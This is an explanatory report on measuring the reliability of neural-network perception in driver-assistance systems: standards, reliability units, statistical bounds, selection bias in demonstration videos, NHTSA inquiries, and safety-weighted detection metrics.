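# Assessing the reliability of learned perception systems for driver assistance

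## Driver assistance, learned perception and the meaning of reliability

Driver assistance functions warn the driver, brake, steer or control the car's speed while a human driver stays responsible for driving. They include adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, the display of road signs on the dashboard, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent. All of them depend on a perception system, which consists of sensors (cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) and the software that turns their raw signals into a list of objects, signs and lanes. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures instead of programming with rules. Judging how reliably such a system works on the road takes several kinds of evidence, and the first difficulty is defining "reliably".

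### The levels, and the driver who supervises

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, defines the six levels normally used to classify these functions. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. The system controls either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, but the human must still watch the road. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor". From Level 3 upwards the system monitors the road. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over, a Level 4 car needs nobody within a limited domain, and a Level 5 car would need nobody anywhere.

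"Driver assistance" is SAE's name for Level 1 alone. SAE excludes emergency braking from its definition of driving automation because it acts only momentarily, and warnings because they take over no part of the driving. Common usage is wider, and Rahman, Liu and colleagues, in *ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*, use "advanced driver assistance" for everything from Level 0 to Level 2. The wider sense is better for questions of perception because one camera and one computer may serve both emergency braking and Level 2 steering. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between what SAE's levels define and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

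An SAE level describes a division of roles. It does not indicate how many stop signs the camera system finds or what the driver is actually doing. For example, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver in SAE's terms.

The driver complicates every measurement. Suppose a system misses one stop sign in 1,000, and the driver catches 99 of every 100 signs that the system misses. Together they miss one sign in 100,000. The result is the same if the system misses one sign in 100 and the driver overlooks only one in 1,000 of those. A crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of system and driver, and separating their contributions requires further data. Multiplying the two rates is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the system and driver fail independently, when low sun can dazzle a camera and a driver at the same moment. The driver's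 vigilance can also change as the system improves. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that people who supervise well-behaved automation soon over-trust it and react more slowly when something goes wrong. As the system misses fewer signs, a larger share of those misses may therefore get past the driver. Careful drivers bias the record in the other direction, because braking early removes the evidence of whether the system would have braked.

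### One stop sign, from camera to brake

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera recording 30 frames a second (the figures here are round and illustrative). A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently needs about 53 metres to stop, so a useful warning has to come before that point. If the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 50-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers about 15 pixels at 100 metres and 29 pixels at 53 metres. The car travels between those two points in 3.4 seconds, so the system has about 100 frames in which to detect the sign.

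The network receives each frame as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. It outputs boxes around parts of the image, each with a class ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked that, for example, about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are right. Software then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, say 0.5.

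Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A miss is a relevant object that the system does not report, or reports too late to act on. A false detection is a report of an object that is absent or is actually something else. Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. On a test route with 1,000 stop signs, a threshold of 0.5 might yield 990 reports, 970 of them real, for a recall of 97% and a precision of 98%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might leave 905 reports, 900 of them real, which would raise precision to 99.4% but lower recall to 90%. Either figure is therefore easy to improve by worsening the other, without any change to the network.

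The software then tracks the sign by linking boxes in successive frames that seem to belong to the same object. It may accept the sign only after, for instance, five detections in eight frames. This filters out detections that last a single frame and keeps track of the sign when a lorry briefly blocks the view. It also takes time, and there is little to spare when the sign appears late from behind a parked van.

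The system may then combine the track with other sources. A map may show a stop sign at this junction, which supports a weak camera detection, but the map may be older than the sign. Radar measures distance and speed well and helps greatly with vehicles, but it cannot read a sign. Designers have to decide in advance what the system does when these sources conflict. The system also has to determine whether the sign applies to this car, since a correctly detected stop sign may face the side road.

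The function acts only at this point, by showing an icon, sounding a warning or slowing the car. Rahman and colleagues divide driver assistance into two blocks, detection and control. A test of a whole car measures both together. If the car fails to slow, an outside observer cannot tell whether, for example, the network scored the sign at 0.3, the tracker waited too long, the map was outdated or the brake command was weak.

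### Training, and failure with nothing broken

To train the network, people collect images and label every sign, vehicle and pedestrian in them. The network may have millions of internal weights, which start at arbitrary values. A training program feeds it images, measures how far its output lies from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the output fits the examples, and the engineers check the network on labelled images kept out of training. Nobody writes a rule that a stop sign is a red octagon, so the fitted weights alone determine how the network responds to an image unlike its examples.

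Gaps in the training examples therefore matter a great deal. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reviewed eight public collections of pedestrian images from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain, and none included snow, fog or smoke. Three included night scenes, but had no labels for whether the car's headlights were on low or high beam. Hsu then drove 11 cars at 40 km/h towards a test pedestrian on a track, by day and by night, and counted a forward collision warning as a detection. The pedestrian crossed from either side, stood still facing away, or walked away ahead of the car. Night results with high beam resembled daytime results, but the other night results differed considerably. Some cars behaved differently depending on whether the pedestrian was crossing, and the 11 cars showed no common pattern.

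Hsu attributes the inconsistency to the uncertainty of deep neural networks, and adds that a broken sensor would be obvious within a few runs because there would be no alarm at all. This is plausible, though a test of a whole car cannot separate the network's effect from that of the threshold, the tracker or the manufacturer's choice of when to warn. The public datasets also give only a rough indication of what manufacturers train on, because manufacturers keep their own data private. Neither limitation changes the main observation that cars with no apparent defect warned of a person in one light and behaved differently in another.

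### Three standards

Traditional safety engineering deals mostly with things that break. The ISO 26262 series, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles (ISO, 2018). It covers faults such as a cracked solder joint in the camera or a programming error that freezes the image. It does not cover how well a working system performs. The first edition expressly excluded nominal performance, even for functions such as adaptive cruise control (ISO, 2011).

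ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as intended. The causes it lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it singles out machine learning as a field where these causes matter. The weakness may lie in the specification (it omits an uncommon sign) or in the performance (the sensor's range is too short, or the network confuses two classes). Either can stay dormant until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency-braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Replacing the camera with an identical one would not fix this. The remedies are better data, a better sensor or a narrower domain of use, and testers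 must search for triggering conditions, including those the developers do not yet know of.

Neither standard covers in much detail how to build and check a trained network. Hsu, whose paper predates ISO/PAS 8800, counted both among the conventional approaches that do not deal with machine learning comprehensively. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends the two standards for parts of the vehicle that use AI. It adds a model of how errors in those parts arise, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and a life cycle for datasets, so that someone is responsible for treating a gap such as missing snow scenes as a safety problem. It also covers monitoring and retraining after sale. ISO considers the applications too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk.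 Each project must therefore assemble its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI parts are safe enough, and the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own limit on, for example, how many stop signs the system may miss.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval may be time, operating cycles or distance, and the unit must be stated. As a quantity, reliability is a probability, and SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, adds that the function must be explicit. For driver assistance, reliability is therefore the probability that the perception system does a stated task correctly, under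 stated conditions, over a stated interval.

A claim that a system is "99% reliable" at stop signs omits most of this. Suppose a driver covers 30 kilometres a day in town and passes ten stop signs.

| 99% of | What the figure means for this driver |
|---|---|
| frames | On average one missed frame in the 100 that matter on each approach. Anything from no missed signs to one sign in 100, depending on how the missed frames cluster |
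| encounters | One missed sign every ten days, about 36 a year |
| kilometres without a miss | About 110 kilometres a year with a missed sign in them, or roughly three signs in every 100 |

The frame figure is the hardest to interpret. If the missed frames are scattered, tracking fills the gaps and the driver never notices, but if they all fall in one approach out of 100, the system misses that sign completely and the average over frames is the same. The encounter, meaning one approach to one sign from the first possible sighting until the car has passed it, is therefore usually the better unit. Even with 99% of encounters handled correctly, the probability of passing 100 signs without a miss is only about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100), if misses are independent. The figure for kilometres depends on where the signs are, so a system that cannot recognise stop signs at all would score 100%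 on a motorway without any.

False detections need a separate count, usually per kilometre or per hour, because they involve no real sign and so cannot be expressed as a rate per encounter.

Reliability also depends on driving conditions. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the makers intend a function to work, and an average over it can hide large differences. A system that detects 99.5% of signs by day and 95% by night scores 99% overall if 11% of the encounters are at night. For a driver with half of their encounters at night, the same system detects about 97%, and the misses nearly triple. Speed can matter as much as light. Rahman and colleagues ran 131 emergency-braking tests on two cars, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Jetta, at speeds up to 60 km/h, and both cars failed in tests at 50 to 60 km/h. An overall success rate from such tests would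 depend heavily on how many the team ran at each speed.

An example of a testable claim is that the system reports a stop sign at least 53 metres ahead in 99% of encounters on town roads, by day, without snow and at up to 50 km/h.

### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Benchmark accuracy is a score on a fixed collection of labelled images. It can differ from reliability on the road because the mix of signs on a given route can differ from the mix in the collection. Suppose a network finds 95% of the stop signs in a benchmark and misses only those half-hidden by leaves. If a commuter passes ten stop signs, one of them overgrown, the network may miss that sign every morning, making it 90% reliable on that route. For a neighbour whose route has no overgrown signs, it would be 100% reliable.

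Robustness is the capacity to keep performing as conditions vary. Radar is robust in this sense. Rahman and colleagues cite measurements in which it still had a range of 260 metres in heavy fog. However, it is useless for reading stop signs in any weather. Conversely, a camera system that fails in every snowfall may be very reliable if its domain is dry roads in daylight.

Safety concerns harm, which depends on much besides perception. A dashboard display that misses one stop sign in ten is unreliable, but it does not harm an attentive driver who reads the signs anyway. More troubling, a reliable system can still lead to harm. A motorway assistant may be highly reliable on motorways but not react to a stop sign when a driver switches it on in a town. ISO classes this use as foreseeable misuse, which the developer must take into account, and notes that misuse can result from overconfidence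 in the system. In another ISO example, a Level 2 car follows a wrong path because of a perception weakness, the driver is not paying attention, and the camera that should detect the inattention misses it. Harm in this example requires all three failures, and only the first depends directly on the reliability of the forward-facing perception system.

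## What one correct detection shows

The simplest evidence for a car's perception system is a video of the car coping with a difficult situation. Tesla relied on such a video when it replied to a driver's post on the social network X, "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is a Level 2 function that works on town streets as well as motorways. Tesla's reply is one of 15 public statements in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter the agency sent to Tesla on 2 July while investigating nine crashes in reduced visibility.

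Taking the video as evidence that the system reliably handles hard cases means assuming that the system handled this hard case and that the case is typical of hard cases. Viewers can easily accept both assumptions too quickly, and even if both are true, a single success supports a much weaker conclusion.

### From the clip to the claim

A viewer of the video sees what the car did but has to guess what the system detected. On a snowy road, it might have found the edges of the lane, or it might have followed the tail lights of a car ahead. If there was no obstacle in the road, the drive doesn't show whether the system would have detected one. The driver may also have helped. NHTSA notes that the driver filmed the road from inside the cabin with a camera or phone, and such footage might not show a foot on the accelerator or a warning on the screen.

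The case must also have been hard for the system. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Often, wipers can clear rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a change of exposure can compensate for a light shining into the camera. A night drive through rain can therefore look impressive on video without testing the system much.

It is harder to judge whether the case is typical. "Whiteout" could mean snowfall in which a car is still visible at 100 metres, or snowfall that hides the end of the bonnet. One video shows one density of snow, on one road, at one speed. It probably comes from the milder end of the range, since many drivers take over or stay at home when they can see nothing. It also covers only one version of the software. Elsewhere in the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term that Tesla often uses in its internal documents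 on system performance. In software engineering generally, a regression is something that worked before an update and works less well afterwards, so a system that succeeded last winter may not succeed this winter.

### How much a run of successes rules out

Suppose that the system did handle the case and that the case was a fair draw from the hard ones. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in a case of this kind. The probability of *n* independent successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability:

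*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes, with no failure | 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | meaningless (300%) |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule of three works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is accurate enough for most purposes when there are about 20 or more successes.

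A bound of 95% after one success means that a system which fails 19 times in 20 would still produce a success like this once in 20 attempts. One success cannot rule out a failure rate that high, but the bound does not mean that the system being assessed probably fails. Someone who finds this standard too severe might instead start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one success, the expected failure probability is then one in three, and the 95% bound is 78%. Anyone who thinks the system is better than that must be relying on other reasons, such as test results.

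Showing with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 99% of stop signs would take about 300 encounters without a miss. A system that detects exactly 99% of signs would miss three in 300 on average and has only a 5% chance of missing none. A system that detects 99.9% would get through 300 without a miss about 74% of the time. A single miss in 300 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 470 encounters in total, with no further miss.

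These figures assume that the encounters are independent. The 100 or so useful frames on the approach to one sign are nearly identical, so they count as one success at most. Driving past the same sign 300 times is better, because the light and traffic change, but 300 successes at a sign in the open are no evidence of how well the system detects overgrown ones.

### Selection

Another way to weigh a success is by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. One success favours a detector with 99% recall over one with 90% recall by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). A viewer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the better one a probability of about 52%. Twenty independent successes favour it by 6.7 to 1. One failure favours the poorer detector by 10 to 1, enough to cancel about 24 successes.

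This assumes that the viewer would also have seen a failure. Suppose instead that a driver tries the same kind of scene several times and posts a video if any attempt succeeds. With two attempts, the probability of a post is 99.99% for the better detector and 99% for the poorer one, so the ratio falls to 1.01. With three attempts it falls to 1.001, and the video is practically useless for distinguishing the two detectors.

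If 1,000 drivers each film one attempt with a detector that finds only one object in 100, at least one of them will almost certainly film a success. A viewer who sees only that recording cannot tell this detector from one that finds 99 in 100. Knowing the number of successes would help only if the viewer also knew the number of attempts.

Shared videos can give a biased picture of a system's reliability even when everyone is honest. Drivers film what looks interesting and post what went well, other users share the most striking videos, and the company replies to a few of them. Data can also go missing without anyone choosing to leave it out. In a letter about Tesla's crash data, US Senator Markey's office warned that some crashes reportedly transmit no data and that the resulting "self-selected dataset" may undercount some of the most serious incidents.

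### NHTSA's four questions

The whiteout post appears in Request 12 of NHTSA's letter. The agency took its 15 examples from Tesla's website, public statements, videos and other public content. For each one it asks Tesla:

- whether the example is accurate and consistent with the system's intended capabilities as designed;
- whether it is accurate and consistent with the capabilities that the system has demonstrated in testing or deployment;
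- whether it implies a higher level of capability or automation than the system currently has;
- whether Tesla has taken or plans any steps to revise or clarify it, to reduce the potential for misunderstanding or misuse.

The whiteout post shows why it is useful to separate demonstrated from implied capabilities. "Can drive in whiteout conditions" may mean that the system has done so at least once, which the video supports if it shows what it appears to show. It may also mean that a driver can rely on the system in a whiteout, which would take hundreds of drives to support. Tesla could truthfully claim the first, while many drivers take the post to mean the second.

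Two other examples make broader claims. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. His claim is false if FSD fails in any one condition, and those three are possible examples. A defender could say that "operate" means only that the function stays switched on, but that would do little to reassure a driver. Tesla also responded to a video of FSD steering around an emergency vehicle by writing that the system "can interpret & adapt to unexpected scenarios in real-time". The video shows only one scenario, which the engineers had probably expected, since emergency vehicles are a familiar problem for driver assistance.

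Not all 15 examples are arguments from a clip; one relies on fleet mileage, and several are mainly about what the driver may do. Musk shared a video in which a driver makes and drinks an espresso, with legs crossed away from the pedals, while FSD is engaged. A drive like this is cleaner evidence about the system than a supervised one because the driver contributes so little to the result. However, such videos are heavily selected, since an attempt that ended in a crash would be unlikely to appear in a promotional video.

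In Request 12, NHTSA asks questions but does not find that any of the posts is false. Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for part of the response. The public may never see the answers. Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response in the same investigation, and no public version of that response is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

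### One failure

A video of a failure needs the same scrutiny as a video of a success. If it is genuine, one missed stop sign is enough to refute the claim that the system never misses them, which no number of successes could prove. A failure can also help engineers find its cause. If the dashboard display shows a lorry where there is only a bridge, they know to check whether the system confuses the two. A single failure doesn't establish the failure rate, which could be one in ten encounters or one in ten million.

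A petition about Tesla's robotaxis illustrates the problem. The cars are driverless, so they fall outside driver assistance, but the same reasoning applies. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is the opening summary for petition DP26010, which alleges that the cars break the speed limit in active school zones and includes three links to videos. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a file on 9 October. The summary lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries, in an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles. Three are the social media reports in the petition. The fourth comes from NHTSA's own records and may be the petition itself, which has a reference number there, so the evidence may amount to three videos.

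A useful failure rate would divide the four incidents by the number of times the cars drove through active school zones, not by 1,000 cars. If 1,000 cars each did so twice a day for 20 school days, they would make 40,000 passes, and the rate would be one in 10,000. However, Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that independent counts up to June put the active fleet at only a few dozen cars. With 50 cars, the rate would be one in 500. Both rates assume that somebody filmed and reported every incident, and the true rate could be much higher if they did not.

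The videos may not show the cause either. A car that speeds past a school may have missed the sign, which would be a failure of perception, or it may have read the sign correctly but kept pace with the traffic.

NHTSA had not decided the petition when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) appeared on 19 October. The agency has until 21 January 2027, 120 days from receipt, to decide. If it grants the petition, it can open a formal investigation into whether a defect exists, and if it denies the petition, it closes the file. Neither decision would be an estimate of how often the cars speed.

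An earlier NHTSA decision, unrelated to perception, gives some idea of how the agency treats a single case. A Tesla owner petitioned it about the manual door releases on the 2022 Model 3. NHTSA denied the petition after reviewing the complaints he submitted, its own databases and other information it held. According to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules*, the agency found one matching complaint for 179,031 cars, the petitioner's own. NHTSA also thought new rules were the better remedy, so the lack of other complaints may not have been decisive.

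Repeated failures are more informative than one, even when the total number of encounters is unknown. In November 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the driverless-car company Waymo about a complaint from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). These incidents show that the fault recurs, and their dates can help check whether a repair worked. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025, but Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. One genuine recurrence after an update is enough to refute the claim that the update completely fixed the fault.

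Public reports of failures can also prompt a proper assessment of driver assistance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) followed allegations that cars with FSD engaged had made manoeuvres that may break traffic law. The agency said it aimed to assess how accurately FSD detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds appropriately.

### When a demonstration is informative

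Anecdotes are much better evidence when the question is whether a system can do something at all. Suppose an engineer claims that no camera system can detect a pedestrian 40 metres away in dense fog. Assume that a system without this ability would report a pedestrian in the right place by accident once in 1,000 attempts, while a capable system would do so half the time. One success is then 500 times as likely from a capable system as from an incapable one. The ratio is so large because successes should be very rare if the engineer is right. Selective reporting can still weaken the evidence. If the success was picked from 1,000 undisclosed attempts, an incapable system had a 63% chance of at least one lucky success, a capable system was almost certain to have one, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

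One correct detection can refute the claim that a system cannot detect something, much as one failure can refute the claim that it never fails. Failures tend to matter more in disputes about driver assistance, because hardly anyone doubts that these systems can detect a stop sign, and people usually disagree about whether misses are rare enough.

A tester can avoid the selection problem by choosing the place, the time and the standard for success before the drive, then publishing the result whatever it is. Under those conditions, success in a hard case is stronger evidence than success in an easy one. If a good system handles a scene 80% of the time and a poor one 20%, a single success favours the good system by 4 to 1. That is about as much evidence as 14 or 15 routine successes that each favour it by 1.1 to 1. One such trial is still weak evidence about other scenes, but it is a real test,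 unlike a video chosen because the system succeeded.

### Clips and drivers' trust

NHTSA is concerned that drivers treat videos of successes as a reason to supervise less. Digital Trends reports that the agency told Tesla its posts, including reposted videos, may encourage viewers to see FSD (Supervised) as a robotaxi. In one reposted video, a driver used FSD to reach a hospital while having a heart attack. The agency asked Tesla to revisit its communications. In other correspondence, it asked how Tesla reconciles its public statements with the instructions in its owner's manuals to keep hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

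The concern is plausible, but it is a regulator's judgement, not a measurement of what viewers come to believe. The finding that people soon over-trust automation that performs well is about people supervising it themselves. Watching other people's videos might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one because the videos leave out failures, and finding out would take a separate study.

A driver's own experience includes the failures the driver notices, but it accumulates slowly. Someone who passes ten stop signs a day and sees the system miss none in a month has observed 300 successes. These would lower the upper bound on the miss rate only to 1%, even if they were independent, which they are not on a regular commute.

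## Detection errors and their consequences for driving

Developers can run a detector, the part of the perception system that draws boxes around objects, on thousands of labelled images and count its errors in an afternoon, without road testing. The scores are useful for comparing detectors but less useful for judging their effect on driving, because many errors would never change what the car or the driver does, while a few could cause a crash.

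### Overlap and average precision

The tester first needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose a stop sign fills a box of 30 by 30 pixels, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 20 × 30 = 600 pixels, the union is 900 + 900 − 600 = 1,200, and the IoU is 0.5, which just meets the common threshold. If the sign is further away and fills only 15 by 15 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives an overlap of 75, a union of 375 and an IoU of 0.2. The tester then records a miss and a false detection, even though the network responded to the sign.

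Other tests judge detections by distance. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The nuScenes rule accepts a detection if the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes lie within a set distance of each other on the road, from 0.5 to 4 metres.

Each confidence threshold gives one pair of values for precision and recall. If the tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots the pairs, they form the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) condenses the curve into a number between 0 and 1:

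AP = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

Here *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall at the *n*-th threshold, so each gain in recall is weighted by the precision at that threshold. Suppose the test images contain five stop signs and the detector draws six boxes, listed here from highest to lowest score.

| Score | Is the box right? | Precision so far | Recall so far | Added to AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
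| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The AP is 0.68. The detector never draws a box around the fifth sign, so recall stops at 0.8. Benchmarks with several object classes usually report the AP averaged over the classes, which is called mean average precision, or mAP.

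AP covers all thresholds, but a detector in a car typically runs at one. At a threshold of 0.65, this detector has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. An engineer choosing a detector for a car needs those two figures more than the AP of 0.68.

AP also gives every object in a class the same weight. The AP is 0.68 whether the fifth sign stands at the next junction or faces a side street that the car will never enter. When a tester pools all classes into one recall figure, missing a parked car 50 metres away lowers the figure as much as missing a child in front of the bonnet. Separate scores for cars and pedestrians help only partly, since the child still counts no more than an adult on the far pavement.

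### Frames and encounters

Benchmarks usually count objects frame by frame. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has a labelled frame every half second, so a car that stays in view throughout counts about 40 times, while a child who runs into the road and is visible for one second counts twice.

A detector is far more likely to miss a sign throughout an approach if its missed frames cluster together. Suppose it finds a sign in 90% of frames, and the car has ten useful frames on each approach. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.1 to the power of 10, or 1 in 10 billion. If whatever hides the sign in one frame hides it in all ten, the chance is 1 in 10.

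Real approaches lie between these extremes, probably a long way from the first. For example, branches might hide the sign from the network throughout 5% of approaches, while on the others the network has a 94.7% chance of detecting the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. The average over frames is again 90%, and the system misses one sign in 20. Nearly all the missed signs are hidden by branches, so improving detection of unobstructed signs would raise the average but barely change the number of signs missed.

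A tester can tell which case applies by grouping frames into encounters and recording when the system first confirmed each object. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, separate hazards that the perception system detects on time, detects late or overlooks. They model automated vehicles, but the same three outcomes apply to driver assistance. Their model also includes how long the system overlooks a hazard. For fast driving between junctions, they use an average of 0.8 seconds (a rate of 4,500 per hour). At 15 metres per second, where their "fast" category begins, the car covers 12 metres in that time. That delay is harmless if the hazard is 200 metres away but may be decisive at 30 metres.

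### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's remedy is to keep precision and recall but give each object a weight between 0 and 1. The weight combines three scores, based on the object's present distance, the closest distance at which it would pass if both vehicles held their speed and direction, and the time until that closest point. Each score has the form

score = 1 − (*x*/*Z*)², or 0 if *x* is larger than *Z*

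where *x* is the measured distance or time and *Z* is a limit beyond which the tester considers the object irrelevant. The combined weight is

weight = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × (1 − score₃)

One setting uses limits of 30 metres for present distance, 20 metres for passing distance and 8 seconds for time. Suppose a car is 27 metres away and will pass within 2 metres of the test vehicle in 2 seconds. It scores 0.19 for present distance, 0.99 for passing distance and 0.94 for time, and its weight is almost 1. A second car is also 27 metres away but is moving away from the test vehicle, so its scores for passing distance and time are zero and its weight is 0.19.

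Ceccarelli and Montecchi define safety-weighted recall as the total weight of the objects found divided by the total weight of all real objects. A detector that finds only one of these two cars has an ordinary recall of 50%, whichever one it finds. If it also estimates that car's position and speed correctly, its safety-weighted recall is 84% for the approaching car and 16% for the other. Their companion measure, reliability-weighted precision, penalises a false detection more heavily if the imaginary object would be more dangerous. "Reliability" here means only driving on without needless interruptions.

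The measures were applied to cars in 150 nuScenes scenes, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true position, the ranking of the nine detectors differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. Seven of the nine detectors build on the same network design, so some of these changes in rank may reflect small differences in score. The weights also help identify the worst errors. In one frame, a camera-only detector missed a car very close to the test vehicle. That miss had a weight of 0.98, while several others in the frame had a weight of zero.

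The formula has two weaknesses. A single score of 1 raises the weight to 1, so an object on an exact collision course gets full weight even if the collision is a minute away. A car that will pass safely in the next lane also scores almost as high as one in the same lane. A tester who used these weights to decide which errors to fix first would have to sort out such cases by hand.

### Comparing planned paths

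Another approach is to let a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, determine which errors matter. Philion and colleagues proposed this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). The tester runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compares the results. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, the planner predicts a probability distribution for the car's position at several moments up to 4 seconds ahead. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

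divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

In this sum, *p* is the probability of a position in one distribution and *q* is its probability in the other. A perfect detector scores 0.

In a simplified example, the planner chooses only between stopping before a crossing and driving on. Given the true objects, including a child on the crossing, it assigns stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the child, that probability falls to 10%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the planner's probabilities stay the same, the divergence is 0. The divergence distinguishes these errors without anyone having to assign weights to children and parked cars in advance.

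In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) used this measure to rescore every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The new scores correlated somewhat with mAP but responded differently to speed, dense traffic, bends and junctions.

### A stop sign within stopping distance

For a stop sign, the relevant consequence is simple enough to test without a planner: the system has to recognise the sign while the car can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the American standards institute NIST, made this their criterion. Their subject is automated vehicles, but the timing matters just as much when a driver has to brake. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

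distance = *s* × *r*/3.6 + *s*²/(250 × *f*)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives just under 26 metres, and the study uses 25.55. With a friction of 0.25 for wet asphalt, it gives 50.7 metres.

The team ran five detectors on the same images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. All five are general-purpose networks trained on COCO, a public image collection. The team set any "stop sign" score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and remain at or above 0.75 from then on. This is a strict test of agreement, because if one network scores zero, the other four must average 0.94.

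Most of the images came from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car approached the sign at a constant 30 mph. A first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more things that made the sign harder to see, including trees, poles, graffiti and changes to the sign's colours and texture.

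In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. Some of the scenarios that failed were:

| Simulated conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0 | below 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
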